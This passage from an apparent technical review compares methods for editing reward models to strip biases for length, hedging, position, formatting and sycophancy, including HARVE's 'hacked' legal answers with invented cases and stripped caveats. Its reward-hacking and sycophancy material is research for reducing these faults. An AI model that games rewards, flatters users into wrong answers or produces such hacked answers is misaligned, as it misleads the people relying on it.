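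The edit almost eliminated the penalty, but it made scores worse on questions whose answers Skywork-Llama-8B had learned. Before the edit, the model correctly scored the direct version higher on nearly all of these questions. Afterward, it scored the hedged version higher on about a third of them. A language model trained on these scores might learn to hedge unnecessarily.

The edit also improved the preference for directness by making it depend more on whether the model knew the answer. Before the edit, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred directness at nearly the same rate when it knew the answer as when it did not (99.7% against 98.6%). Afterwards, the rates were 65.4% and 33.7%. The edit seems to have removed a fixed bonus for directness and exposed a weaker preference that varies sensibly with the question. A partial edit might have kept more of the justified preference for direct answers, but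 Fein and colleagues only tried full removal.

### Position and stated confidence

Position bias means scoring an answer higher because of where it appears in a list. Fein and colleagues moved the right answer through positions A to D and measured the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions. For DeBERTa, which favoured the last option, the standard deviation fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points on GSM8K and from 26.7 to 2.7 on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong answers. The newer models changed much less. On GSM8K, AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 10.8 to 7.9 and Skywork-Qwen-8B from 7.8 to 6.4. Skywork-Llama-8B and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B showed no significant improvement on any dataset.

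A second version of the test listed the options in a sentence and used a single direction to separate "right answer first" from "right answer last". On GSM8K, DeBERTa's accuracy gap between the two positions fell from 37.2 to 8.7 points, but Skywork-Llama-8B's fell only from 24.3 to 19.1. In two of the twenty combinations of model and dataset, the gap grew significantly. DeBERTa apparently added a fixed bonus for position, which a projection can remove. The remaining bias in the newer models probably varies from question to question.

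In the confidence experiment, the researchers added "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to right answers and noted which level scored highest. They measured the Spearman correlation between that level and whether the reward model had picked the right answer. A well-calibrated model would give its highest score to "high" on questions it gets right and to "low" on those it gets wrong.

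| Model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | −0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for the two Llama-based models, which had started out better calibrated. In those models, the directions evidently carried useful information as well as bias. A strength of 1.5, which reverses the original preference instead of removing it, left every model's correlation close to zero.

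The best strength therefore depends on the model, and a developer would have to choose it on separate data. Picking the highest number in each row of the table makes the method look slightly better than it is. Even then, the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B is well within the margin of error.

### The cost on RewardBench 2

Fein and colleagues report that mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 went from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length edit, the position edit, and a combined edit. The results for individual models are more informative. The table gives each model's original accuracy, then the change in points after each edit:

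| Model | Accuracy before editing (%) | Length edit | Position edit | Hedging edit | Confidence edit | Combined edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.4 | −2.2 | −2.1 | −2.2 | −2.3 | −0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 69.8 | −0.8 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −1.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.6 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 79.8 | −1.9 | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.4 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.5 |

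The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models lost at most half a percentage point of accuracy. The largest loss in a model that works well was 1.9 points, or about 35 extra errors in 1,865 prompts, for AllenAI-Llama-8B after the length edit. That model's length bias also improved the most among the four newer models. DeBERTa started barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so its results can't show whether an edit makes an accurate model less accurate.

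The researchers tested whether each edit lowered accuracy by less than five points, and every edit passed. They chose five points because it is roughly the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. This tolerance is generous, because an edit could drop the best reward model to fifth place and still pass. In the results Malik and colleagues published, first and fifth place are 4.6 points apart. The small losses in the table are better evidence for the method than the test result.

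A single overall score can also hide a large loss in one domain. Fein and colleagues report 89.4 for the unedited Skywork-Llama-8B, while Malik and colleagues report 84.1, counting every domain equally. Counting every prompt equally instead raises Malik and colleagues' score to 88.7, which removes most of the difference. With that weighting, the 160 prompts on precise instruction following make up less than 9% of the total. If an edit reduced Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on these prompts from 66.3% to the 25% expected by chance, the overall score would fall by only about 3.5 points. There is no sign that this happened, but the published results don't include accuracy by domain after the edits.

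The hedging edit changed the preferred response in 257 cases across the five models, or just under 3% of comparisons if the count covers the whole benchmark. Overall scores barely moved because the edit corrected about as many errors as it introduced.

Accuracy measures how often the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one, not by how much. After the combined edit, Skywork-Qwen-8B's accuracy was still 85.4%, but the average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected responses had fallen from 10.68 to 5.52. The hedging direction alone accounted for about 3 points of the original gap, yet accuracy rose slightly without it. In another Skywork model, the hedging edit shrank the average gap from 20.22 to 5.23. Fein and colleagues read the narrower gaps as a sign that the edits removed rewards for superficial features. The directions may also have overlapped with general response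 quality, in which case the edits removed some useful signal that the rest of the hidden state duplicated.

The size of the gap matters for training. In the idealised version of RLHF, halving every difference in reward halves the weight of the reward relative to the language model's original probabilities, so training changes the model less. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that RLHF is slow when a reward model's scores vary little across the language model's answers, however accurate the reward model is. A developer can compensate by rescaling the scores, but would first have to notice the change, and pairwise accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gap.

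Losing a point of accuracy would probably matter more when a reward model is used to choose among answers than when it is used for training. When Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, the models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the results. For RLHF, they found that reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 trained language models about equally well, provided that the reward model and the language model were closely related.

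*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) proves that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful edit from one that went too far or shifted the reward onto another flaw. The proof keeps the reward model, the edit and the benchmark the same and varies only the language model that the reward model will train. Training improves the language model as intended in one case and makes it worse in others. Stable accuracy on RewardBench 2 is therefore a necessary check but not a sufficient one, though the proof doesn't show how often such failures occur.

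### Why the edit failed on sycophancy

In the sycophancy experiment, the user asks a question and suggests an answer, and the reward model scores responses that agree or disagree with that answer. On questions they could answer without a suggestion, all five models showed a sycophancy bias, favouring the user's wrong answer between 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) and 63% (DeBERTa) of the time.

Fein and colleagues built one direction from the difference between agreeing and disagreeing responses and removed it. The table gives simple averages of their results over four datasets. Harmful agreement is how often a model agreed with a wrong suggestion on a question it would otherwise have got right. Helpful agreement is how often it agreed with a right suggestion on a question it would otherwise have got wrong.

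| Model | Harmful agreement (%) | Helpful agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3 → 64.4 | 43.5 → 29.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6 → 34.8 | 47.3 → 25.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8 → 18.3 | 43.6 → 25.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9 → 50.1 | 81.8 → 28.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3 → 24.5 | 39.2 → 26.5 |

Helpful agreement fell more than harmful agreement did in every model. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost about two-thirds of its helpful agreement and almost none of its harmful agreement. On GSM8K, its harmful agreement rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

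This failure was partly due to the experiment's design. The direction separates agreement from disagreement whether or not the user is right, so removing it was bound to affect agreement with both right and wrong suggestions. A better target would be a direction that separates those two kinds of agreement. Fein and colleagues looked for one with a linear classifier on the final-layer hidden states. Its AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.77 across the five models and was 0.61 or lower in four of them. Once the user has endorsed an answer, the final layer seems to hold little linearly decodable information about whether that answer is right.

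Warranted and unwarranted agreement may be easier to separate in a reward model's middle layers. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) studied language models on simple sums and factual questions that they could answer correctly. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to 0.07 by layer 25 and rose again from layer 30. Steering along the direction for unwarranted agreement changed how often the model agreed with wrong claims by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, but changed warranted agreement and praise by only about one point. If reward models have the same structure, Fein and colleagues may have edited at a layer where the two directions had partly merged again. Nobody seems to have tried the same edit in a reward model's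 middle layers.

A linear method had already reduced one form of sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe on a reward model's activations to detect sycophantic answers, and subtracted a multiple of its output from the reward:

new reward = R − λS

Here R is the original reward, S is the probe's sycophancy score, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the probe reads the same hidden state as the head, the penalty is equivalent to subtracting λ times the probe's weights from w. Unlike a projection, the penalty can do more than remove the existing reward for sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman had a language model write up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, comments chosen with the original reward depended more on whether the user had said they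 liked the poem, while those chosen with the new reward depended on it less.

This doesn't contradict Fein and colleagues' result. Opinions about a poem have no right answer, so the experiment couldn't show whether the penalty also removed warranted agreement, and Papadatos and Freedman left the trade-off with general performance to future work. Another option is to retrain the reward model. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li et al., 2026) describes a training method that can handle non-linear biases and reports that it reduces sycophancy, length bias and format bias. The main advantage of a projection over retraining is that the developer can apply it to a finished model.

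### Low- and high-complexity biases

Fein and colleagues divide biases into two classes. Low-complexity biases, such as those for length, hedging and position, involve simple features, and a linear edit can largely correct them. High-complexity biases, such as sycophancy, depend on context and overlap with things the reward model ought to reward. This class also includes sensitivity to writing style, where a reward model's scores change with how typical a text is of a particular language model.

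They describe the division as empirical, so a bias belongs to the low-complexity class if a linear edit fixes it. On its own, that would make the classes useless for predicting whether an edit will work. The researchers therefore ran one round of iterative nullspace projection as a separate check. The table shows how well a linear classifier could read each attribute beforehand, and how well a second one could afterwards:

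| Attribute | AUROC before removal | AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedging | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Writing style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Wrong against right agreement | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

Hedging fits the low-complexity description very well because one direction separates hedged from direct answers, and removing it leaves little to distinguish them. Length also fits, except in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, where the second classifier still reached 0.77.

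The boundary between the classes is less clear than their labels imply. Writing style was easier to detect than position in two of the five models, and its AUROC also fell close to chance after one removal. Fein and colleagues argue that a linear edit can't fix style bias, but they report no attempt to remove a style direction. The sycophancy row isn't comparable with the rows for length and hedging because it contrasts two kinds of agreement, not agreement with disagreement. Plain agreement might be just as linear as hedging, but it isn't what an edit for sycophancy needs to remove.

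### Where agency and communion would fit

Several findings give good reason to expect agency and communion to behave like length or hedging. Linear probes can read human values from language models' hidden states, and adding value vectors changes how language models answer. The difference that Christian and colleagues found between Llama- and Gemma-based reward models is an average leaning across many wordings of a question, much like the fixed bonus for directness. If preference pairs contain little information about values, as work on language models suggests, reward training probably hasn't tied agency or communion to accuracy, and an edit could remove the leaning without much effect on RewardBench 2.

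The main reason to expect a high-complexity bias is that communion's effect on the score reverses between "greatest thing" and "worst thing" prompts. Similarly, agreement should raise the score when the user is right and lower it when the user is wrong, so removing communion or agreement alone doesn't isolate the bias. Fein and colleagues also say that abstract concepts such as fairness may resist linear edits, and fairness is one of the moral foundations on which the two families of reward models differ.

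Communion can also be part of what makes an answer good. Someone who asks how to comfort a grieving friend needs an answer about the friendship, and a reward model should score such an answer higher. Removing a communion direction could reduce this justified preference along with the inherited leaning, just as removing the agreement direction reduced the preference for helpful agreement.

The five reward models didn't consistently favour text typical of their own base models, which is some evidence against the value gap being part of a broader style bias. "Freedom" is relatively more probable under Llama than under Gemma, so a reward model that favoured Llama-like text would also favour "freedom". Skywork-Qwen-8B's scores had a correlation of 0.06 with how typical a text was of its base, Qwen3-8B, and 0.17 with how typical it was of Llama 3.1 8B. All five had their highest correlation with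 text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not the base of any of them.

A single edit for all prompts would probably have the same problem as the sycophancy edit. An edit for one kind of question is more likely to work. Among requests for career advice, for example, a general preference for agency could act as a fixed bonus, and removing it might leave intact the preferences that depend on the details of each request. But the hedging results, the closest precedent, suggest that such an edit would also weaken some preferences worth keeping.

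## Do edits of several directions or sparse features work better?

Editing several directions, or a few sparse features, can correct more bias than removing one direction, but nobody has shown that it reduces accuracy less. Three methods from 2026 do this on reward models. HARVE removes several directions from the reward head at once. BiasReducer chooses among seven stylistic attributes and limits how much accuracy each edit can lose. SteerRM switches off sparse autoencoder features in the early layers. All three target faults such as fake citations, padding and heavy formatting, so they apply to agency and communion only by analogy.

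### Removing several directions from the reward head

HARVE's training examples come from RewardHackBench, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues built alongside it. The benchmark has 1,203 pairs of answers, each with a sound "gold" answer and a "hacked" one that looks just as good but contains a flaw. Of these, 784 pairs cover law, policy or compliance. Two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and gold answers, GPT-5-mini rewrote each gold answer to introduce one flaw, and three law students reviewed the pairs. The flaws include invented court cases, missing parts of a legal test, and "hedge stripping", which means deleting needed caveats such as "likely" or "generally". Hacked and gold answers have almost the same average length, so a simple preference for length can't explain most mistakes. The other 419 pairs come from an existing test of instruction following.

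Eight reward models scored the gold answer higher in 68% to 84% of test pairs. They often did poorly when the competing answer had its hedges stripped out, and one Llama-based model chose the gold answer in only 21% of those pairs. Fein and colleagues had found that reward models penalise hedging almost regardless of whether the answer is right, and here that tendency favours bad legal advice.

The edit has four steps:

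1. Pick the three or four legal categories in which the reward model does worst on the training pairs.
2. In each category, keep only the pairs that fooled the model, meaning those in which the hacked answer scored higher.
3. Subtract the gold answer's final hidden state from the hacked answer's, average over those pairs, and scale the result to length one. This gives one direction per category.
4. Remove the space that these directions span from the reward head: w′ = w − αPw, where P is the matrix that projects a vector onto that space.

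The method needs very little data. Each category had about 20 training pairs, and each model misjudged between 3 and 20 of them.

Step 4 uses singular value decomposition to replace overlapping directions with perpendicular ones that span the same space. Without it, the edit would remove the shared part twice. For example, suppose the directions are v₁ = (1, 0, 0) and v₂ = (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the head's weight vector is w = (1, 1, 2). The head's weights on the two directions are then 1 and 1.4. Subtracting both contributions from w gives (−1.12, 0.16, 2), which changes the weight on v₁ from 1 to −1.12 instead of 0. Projecting out the plane that contains v₁ and v₂ gives (0, 0, 2), which has zero weight on both.

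The filter in step 2 matters even more, because many of the unfiltered directions were ones the head already penalised, so removing them would have helped the hacked answers. The cosine similarity between a category's direction and the head averaged −0.05 with all the training pairs and +0.24 with only the fooled pairs. Liu and colleagues take the increase as a sign that fooled pairs better isolate what the model rewards when it makes a mistake. But the positive sign is guaranteed, because step 2 keeps only pairs in which the hacked answer scores higher, and the head's dot product with the average difference equals the average score gap.

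Selecting pairs by score also tilts each direction towards w, and so towards anything else the head rewards. In the smallest InternLM2 model, one direction had a cosine similarity of 0.68 with w. Removing that direction takes away nearly half of the head's squared length, which is a large loss for a correction aimed at one kind of legal error.

The same algebra explains the strengths that Liu and colleagues chose. At α = 1, the average fooled training pair ends in a tie, and the gold answer takes the lead only if α is higher. All their chosen values are above 1, so the edited heads penalise the hacked features. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the better answer higher, before and after the edit:

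| Reward model | α | Targeted categories | Other categories | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 1.25 | 53.2 → 85.5 | 73.1 → 77.5 | 56.9 → 62.0 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 1.10 | 58.9 → 78.9 | 74.2 → 75.4 | 59.6 → 59.5 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 1.25 | 46.5 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 84.4 | 53.0 → 56.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 1.25 | 75.1 → 92.4 | 85.5 → 86.5 | 69.4 → 70.9 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 2.50 | 67.9 → 90.3 | 72.3 → 76.5 | 44.4 → 65.1 |
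| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 1.75 | 57.5 → 87.0 | 75.7 → 76.6 | 50.5 → 54.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 1.10 | 65.9 → 84.4 | 91.2 → 89.6 | 54.7 → 61.2 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1.60 | 73.2 → 88.4 | 82.8 → 80.9 | 62.7 → 63.8 |

Liu and colleagues report average gains of 21.1 points on the targeted categories and 2.4 points on RM-Bench Hard, but their results for individual models average about 24.0 and 5.3 points. They also write that every model improved on the other categories, but three got slightly worse on them. The gains on the targeted categories are large by either average. The average for RM-Bench Hard is less informative, because RM-Mistral-7B accounts for almost half of the improvement. The other seven models gained 3.1 points on average.

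Averages also hide losses in particular domains. On RM-Bench Hard, the edit raised the 3B GRM's accuracy on chat from 31.8% to 64.3% but lowered its accuracy on mathematics from 36.2% to 28.9%. The Qwen-based Skywork model's accuracy on code fell from 44.2% to 37.1%.

More basically, high accuracy on the Hard split doesn't show that an edit preserves accuracy overall. The wrong answer in that split always has an elaborate style, so an edit that goes too far and penalises that style will do well, and the damage will show up only in the Easy split. Liu and colleagues evaluated only the Hard split and also used RM-Bench when choosing α. RM-Mistral-7B, which had by far the largest gain, also had the highest α.

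HARVE beat fine-tuning by 13.7 points on the targeted categories, but the fine-tuning baselines were weak. They used low-rank adaptation on at most 942 preference pairs and left the reward head frozen. Most of the models' scores on RM-Bench barely changed.

It is still unclear whether HARVE needs several directions, because the paper doesn't directly compare its subspace with a single direction averaged over all the fooled pairs. Instead, the researchers split each hacking direction into a style part and a remainder. They estimated a style direction by contrasting the longest and shortest quarters of gold answers, and its cosine similarity with the hacking directions averaged 0.40. Removing only the style part lowered accuracy on the targeted categories by 0.8 points, removing the remainder raised it by 5.3, and removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7.

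Liu and colleagues conclude that reward hacking comes from directions that interact, but a linear head can't produce such an interaction. When an edit fully removes a single direction, the style part and the remainder account for shares of the hacked answer's average lead that add up exactly. The gains in accuracy from removing each part don't have to add up. Suppose a hacked answer leads by 2 points, 1 from style and 1 from the remainder. Removing either part leaves it ahead by 1, so the ranking is still wrong. Removing both erases the lead, and a slightly stronger edit puts the gold answer first. A partial edit that removes half the lead may therefore achieve much less than half the gain in accuracy.

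### Setting the strength with an accuracy budget

BiasReducer comes from an overlapping team with the same first author, Shuang Liu. It covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which ones matter for a given set of answers.

In the first stage, Liu and colleagues train a small encoder and decoder on the differences between chosen and rejected hidden states in about 54,000 Skywork preference pairs. The network works like a sparse autoencoder, except that they reserve one coordinate for each attribute. They use text measurements, such as word count, to train each coordinate to track its attribute. For most of the coordinates, they also use rewritten answers, such as a longer and a shorter version of the same answer, to train which way the coordinate should move. One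 extra coordinate captures the changes that rewriting introduces regardless of its purpose.

The second stage turns each coordinate into an edit. For an attribute with coordinate z, the direction is the covariance Cov(h, z) across individual responses. The edit ablates that direction from the head with strength λ, which plays the same role as α. Liu and colleagues try twelve values of λ between 0.125 and 2 and keep the one that changes scores the most without lowering accuracy on 13,172 held-out Skywork pairs by more than two points. If no value meets that condition, they drop the attribute.

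The third stage chooses edits for a new dataset without using its preference labels. It ranks the attributes by how strongly the original scores vary with each one and by how much each edit would change the scores. A single-edit version applies the top edit, and a multi-edit version combines up to four while keeping the total accuracy loss within the same limit. The table gives average accuracy across five reward models. The fine-tuning column shows the stronger of two training methods.

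| Benchmark | Original (%) | Fine-tuning (%) | One edit (%) | Up to four edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Hard | 52.5 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

The multi-edit version gained 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points over the original models. The first edit produced most of that gain, and the other edits added only 2.1, 2.3 and 0.9 points. Allowing two edits instead of four made little difference. This is the clearest available comparison between one direction and several, and several directions did slightly better.

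The small margin may be partly due to how BiasReducer combines its edits. It applies each edit to the head produced by the previous one, which isn't the same as removing the whole subspace. In the three-dimensional example above, removing v₁ and then v₂ gives (−0.48, 0.64, 2). The second removal brings back a dependence on v₁ with the opposite sign, which HARVE's decomposition avoids.

All three benchmarks test for bias, and none measures general accuracy. Liu and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict from human votes between pairs of chatbot answers. They kept pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much Markdown. A rule that always picked the shorter answer would score 100%. RM-Bench Hard has the weakness already described. The appendices break down its results by subject but give no results for the Easy or Normal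 splits or for RewardBench 2.

The two-point budget is therefore the only protection for ordinary accuracy. It is stricter than the five-point tolerance Fein and colleagues used, but the procedure searches for the largest change the budget allows, so accuracy will tend to drop by most of those two points.

Some such budget is necessary because an edit can greatly raise accuracy on RM-Bench Hard while making the reward model worse at judging ordinary preference pairs. For the 8B GRM, a full-strength edit raised accuracy on the Hard split by 22.8 points. BiasReducer chose a weaker edit that raised it by 9.2 points, apparently because the full-strength edit lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs by more than two points.

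The choice of direction made a bigger difference than the number of edits. Liu and colleagues compared the covariance direction with the decoder's vector for the same coordinate, using a single edit:

| Direction | RM-Bench Hard (points) | Arena-StyleConflict (points) | JudgeBiasBench (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | +6.2 | +15.7 | +6.0 |
| Decoder vector | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.6 |

This complicates the case for editing along decoder vectors, which rests on their resemblance to activation patterns. A covariance direction is an activation pattern too, but a broader one. If the decoder rebuilt hidden states perfectly, so that h = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + …, the covariance direction for attribute a would be

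C_a = Cov(z_a, z₁)·v₁ + Cov(z_a, z₂)·v₂ + …

The covariance direction includes the decoder vector of every feature that varies with the attribute. Long answers in preference data tend to have more headings and bullet points, so an edit for length also removes some of the reward for those. This probably explains much of why the covariance direction does better on tests of style, but it would be a drawback when editing a value. For example, if agentic answers in ordinary data are also more confident, an agency edit built this way would change how the model scores confidence.

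The estimate is also sensitive to the data used. When the researchers computed directions and strengths from the differences between chosen and rejected responses instead of from individual responses, the single-edit gain on Arena-StyleConflict fell from +15.7 points to −0.8, a drop they don't explain.

### Switching off sparse features in the early layers

HARVE and BiasReducer change only the reward head, while *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changes the hidden states in a reward model's first ten layers. It uses sparse autoencoders, each with about 131,000 features, that other researchers had already trained on Llama 3.1 8B.

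The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write answers in Markdown and then remove the markup without changing a word. Filtering left 500 pairs. They ran both versions through the reward model, encoded every token in layers 0 to 9, and averaged each feature's activation over the text. They ranked the features by how much more active they were on the Markdown version, favouring those whose difference varied little from pair to pair, and kept the top ten across all ten layers. Many of the highest-ranked features respond to markup such as double asterisks or heading signs, and most of the top 100 are in layers 1 to 3.

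To score a new answer, SteerRM encodes the hidden states, sets the ten features to zero, decodes the result, and puts it in place of the original hidden states. The weights of the reward model don't change. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench for six Llama-based reward models:

| Reward model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 |
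| QRM | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 |
| URM | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 |
| AllenAI, from Llama base | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 |
| AllenAI, from Llama Instruct | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 |
| Tulu 3 | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 |

On average, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the Hard split but fell by 5.1 on the Easy split and 1.0 on the Normal split. The drop on the Easy split is mostly intended, since a model that rewards formatting gets undeserved credit there. The Normal split best tests whether the model still scores answers on content, because both answers have the same style. Fein and colleagues' simpler edits also lowered accuracy by about one point on RewardBench 2, though the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable.

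SteerRM is the only one of the three methods with published results on all three splits. Its edit reduced the average gap between Easy and Hard from 41.9 points to 29.5, or by about 30%. An edit aimed at Markdown can't remove all of the remaining bias, because the styles in RM-Bench also differ in length. Zeroing more features brought the splits closer together. In the Skywork model, average accuracy peaked at about 72.1% with 30 features, compared with 71.5% with ten, and accuracy on the Normal split stayed between 74.0% and 74.9% throughout.

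Two further tests used the same procedure. In the first, on a Gemma-based GRM with autoencoders trained on Gemma 2, accuracy rose from 39.1% to 44.8% on the Hard split and barely changed on the Normal split. In the second, Sun and colleagues added phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers in 200 pairs. This lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and zeroing politeness features raised it to 66.0%. The recovery is encouraging but imprecise, since it amounts to ten pairs.

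SteerRM changes the representation of every ordinary token, even where none of the ten features is active, because decoding never rebuilds a hidden state exactly. In layers 0 to 9, reconstruction alone shifted the Skywork model's score by an average of 0.65 to 1.14, depending on the layer. The main comparison doesn't separate this shift from the effect of zeroing the features. Scoring RM-Bench with reconstructed hidden states and no features zeroed would show how much of the change comes from the edit itself.

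### Why subtracting a mean difference is a poor test of projection

Sun and colleagues call sparse features "a prerequisite for effective debiasing". Their evidence is a comparison with a method that uses the same 500 pairs but no autoencoder. At each target layer they computed the average hidden state for Markdown answers minus the average for plain ones, and then subtracted that vector from the hidden states of every input. Average accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%:

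| Reward model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 20.8 | 54.0 | 81.5 | 52.1 |
| QRM | 46.8 | 46.4 | 49.6 | 47.6 |
| URM | 20.3 | 54.2 | 80.9 | 51.8 |
| AllenAI, from Llama base | 43.1 | 48.7 | 55.7 | 49.2 |
| AllenAI, from Llama Instruct | 65.1 | 60.9 | 52.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 | 53.9 | 48.6 | 44.4 | 49.0 |

These results are very poor, but the method that produced them shifts every hidden state by the same amount, which is a form of steering rather than projection. Suppose a Markdown answer sits at 1 along the formatting direction and a plain answer sits at 0. Projection moves both to 0, whereas subtracting the mean difference moves them to 0 and −1. The gap between them stays the same, and the plain answer ends up at a value that no ordinary text would have.

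Repeating the subtraction at several layers makes this worse. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives, so most of a difference in one layer remains in the next. If the difference stayed at 1 through ten layers and the edit subtracted it at each one, the Markdown answer would end up at −9 and the plain one at −10. Such a shift can change rankings in the early layers, though not at the final hidden state, and the later layers may respond unpredictably to hidden states so far from normal.

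The scores for Skywork and URM fit this explanation. Their accuracy of about 20% on the Easy split and 81% on the Hard split means the edited models usually chose the plainer answer, whether or not it was right. Their 54% on the Normal split means they had also nearly lost the ability to judge content. An edit that pushed far past the neutral point might reverse the formatting preference this thoroughly, but one that merely mixed up formatting with quality would not be expected to.

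Fein and colleagues used projection, with directions that were also differences of means, and lost little accuracy. But they edited the last layer, while Sun and colleagues edited the early ones, so the two results don't show which approach is better. No one appears to have run a fair comparison, which would project the formatting direction out of the early layers that Sun and colleagues edited, adjust both methods until they reduced formatting bias by the same amount, and then compare accuracy on the Normal split.

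### Do the features need to be sparse?

The best theoretical argument for sparse features is that they are usually inactive. Almost every hidden state has some component along any given direction, so projecting one out changes nearly every score a little. Changing a reward model's weight on a sparse feature affects only the answers that activate it. If a reward model had a clean feature for advice that puts friends first, an editor could reduce its weight without changing the scores of answers about debugging code.

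*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces SARM, a reward model that scores an answer by a weighted sum of sparse features from the middle layer of a language model. SARM averaged 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above the comparable models listed in the paper. Changing the weight of one safety feature raised the scores of safe answers and left other scores largely unchanged, which is the closest thing to a clean edit of something value-like in a reward model. But the developer has to train SARM from the start, so the method can't repair an existing reward model.

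There is little evidence that sparse features capture preferences better than random directions or the full hidden state. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small reward models on 256 directions from a sparse autoencoder. These reached 94.4% accuracy on a safety dataset, compared with 93.0% for random directions and 94.7% for the full hidden state. The sparse directions did slightly better when the reward models filtered data for training a language model, with a score of 79.9 on the same dataset against 78.7 for the full hidden state. Random directions also did surprisingly well in Luo and colleagues' experiments on humour and creativity. Hidden states apparently spread this information so widely that many sets of directions can recover it.

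BiasReducer provides a more direct comparison for editing, although its "sparse" network is not very sparse, with half of its 128 to 256 coordinates active at a time. Cutting the active share to a quarter reduced the multi-edit gains from 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points to 5.6, 7.4 and 1.7. Raising it to three-quarters also reduced the gains.

Training with attribute labels helped more. Liu and colleagues also trained a version without them, then matched each attribute to the coordinate that tracked it best. The average correlation between coordinates and attributes was 0.26 in this version, against 0.55 with supervision. Its multi-edit gains were 5.0, 7.4 and 1.1 points. The unsupervised version sometimes gained more, for example with the 3B GRM on RM-Bench Hard, but the averages agree with AxBench, where labelled examples also improved detection.

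Sparse features are unnecessary for simple attributes such as length and hedging, because ordinary directions already work. SteerRM shows that editing sparse features works in the early layers. They might have an advantage for abstract values, where it matters more to leave unrelated answers unchanged, but the only evidence for that so far is SARM's safety feature.

### What each method would need for a value

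HARVE would need pairs of answers to the same question, one stressing agency and the other communion, that are equally good in other respects. It would also have to drop its filter for pairs that the reward model misranks, because neither answer is a mistake. If an editor kept only the pairs in which the agentic answer scored higher, the resulting direction would suggest a bias towards agency even in a neutral reward model, because about half of the pairs would pass the filter by chance. The editor should use every pair, after checking that the average score gap isn't zero.

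Removing a subspace could be useful because "freedom" and "success" may have different directions. An editor could estimate one direction from pairs about independence and another from pairs about achievement, then remove both in a single step. The edit strength should stay at or below 1 to avoid reversing the preference.

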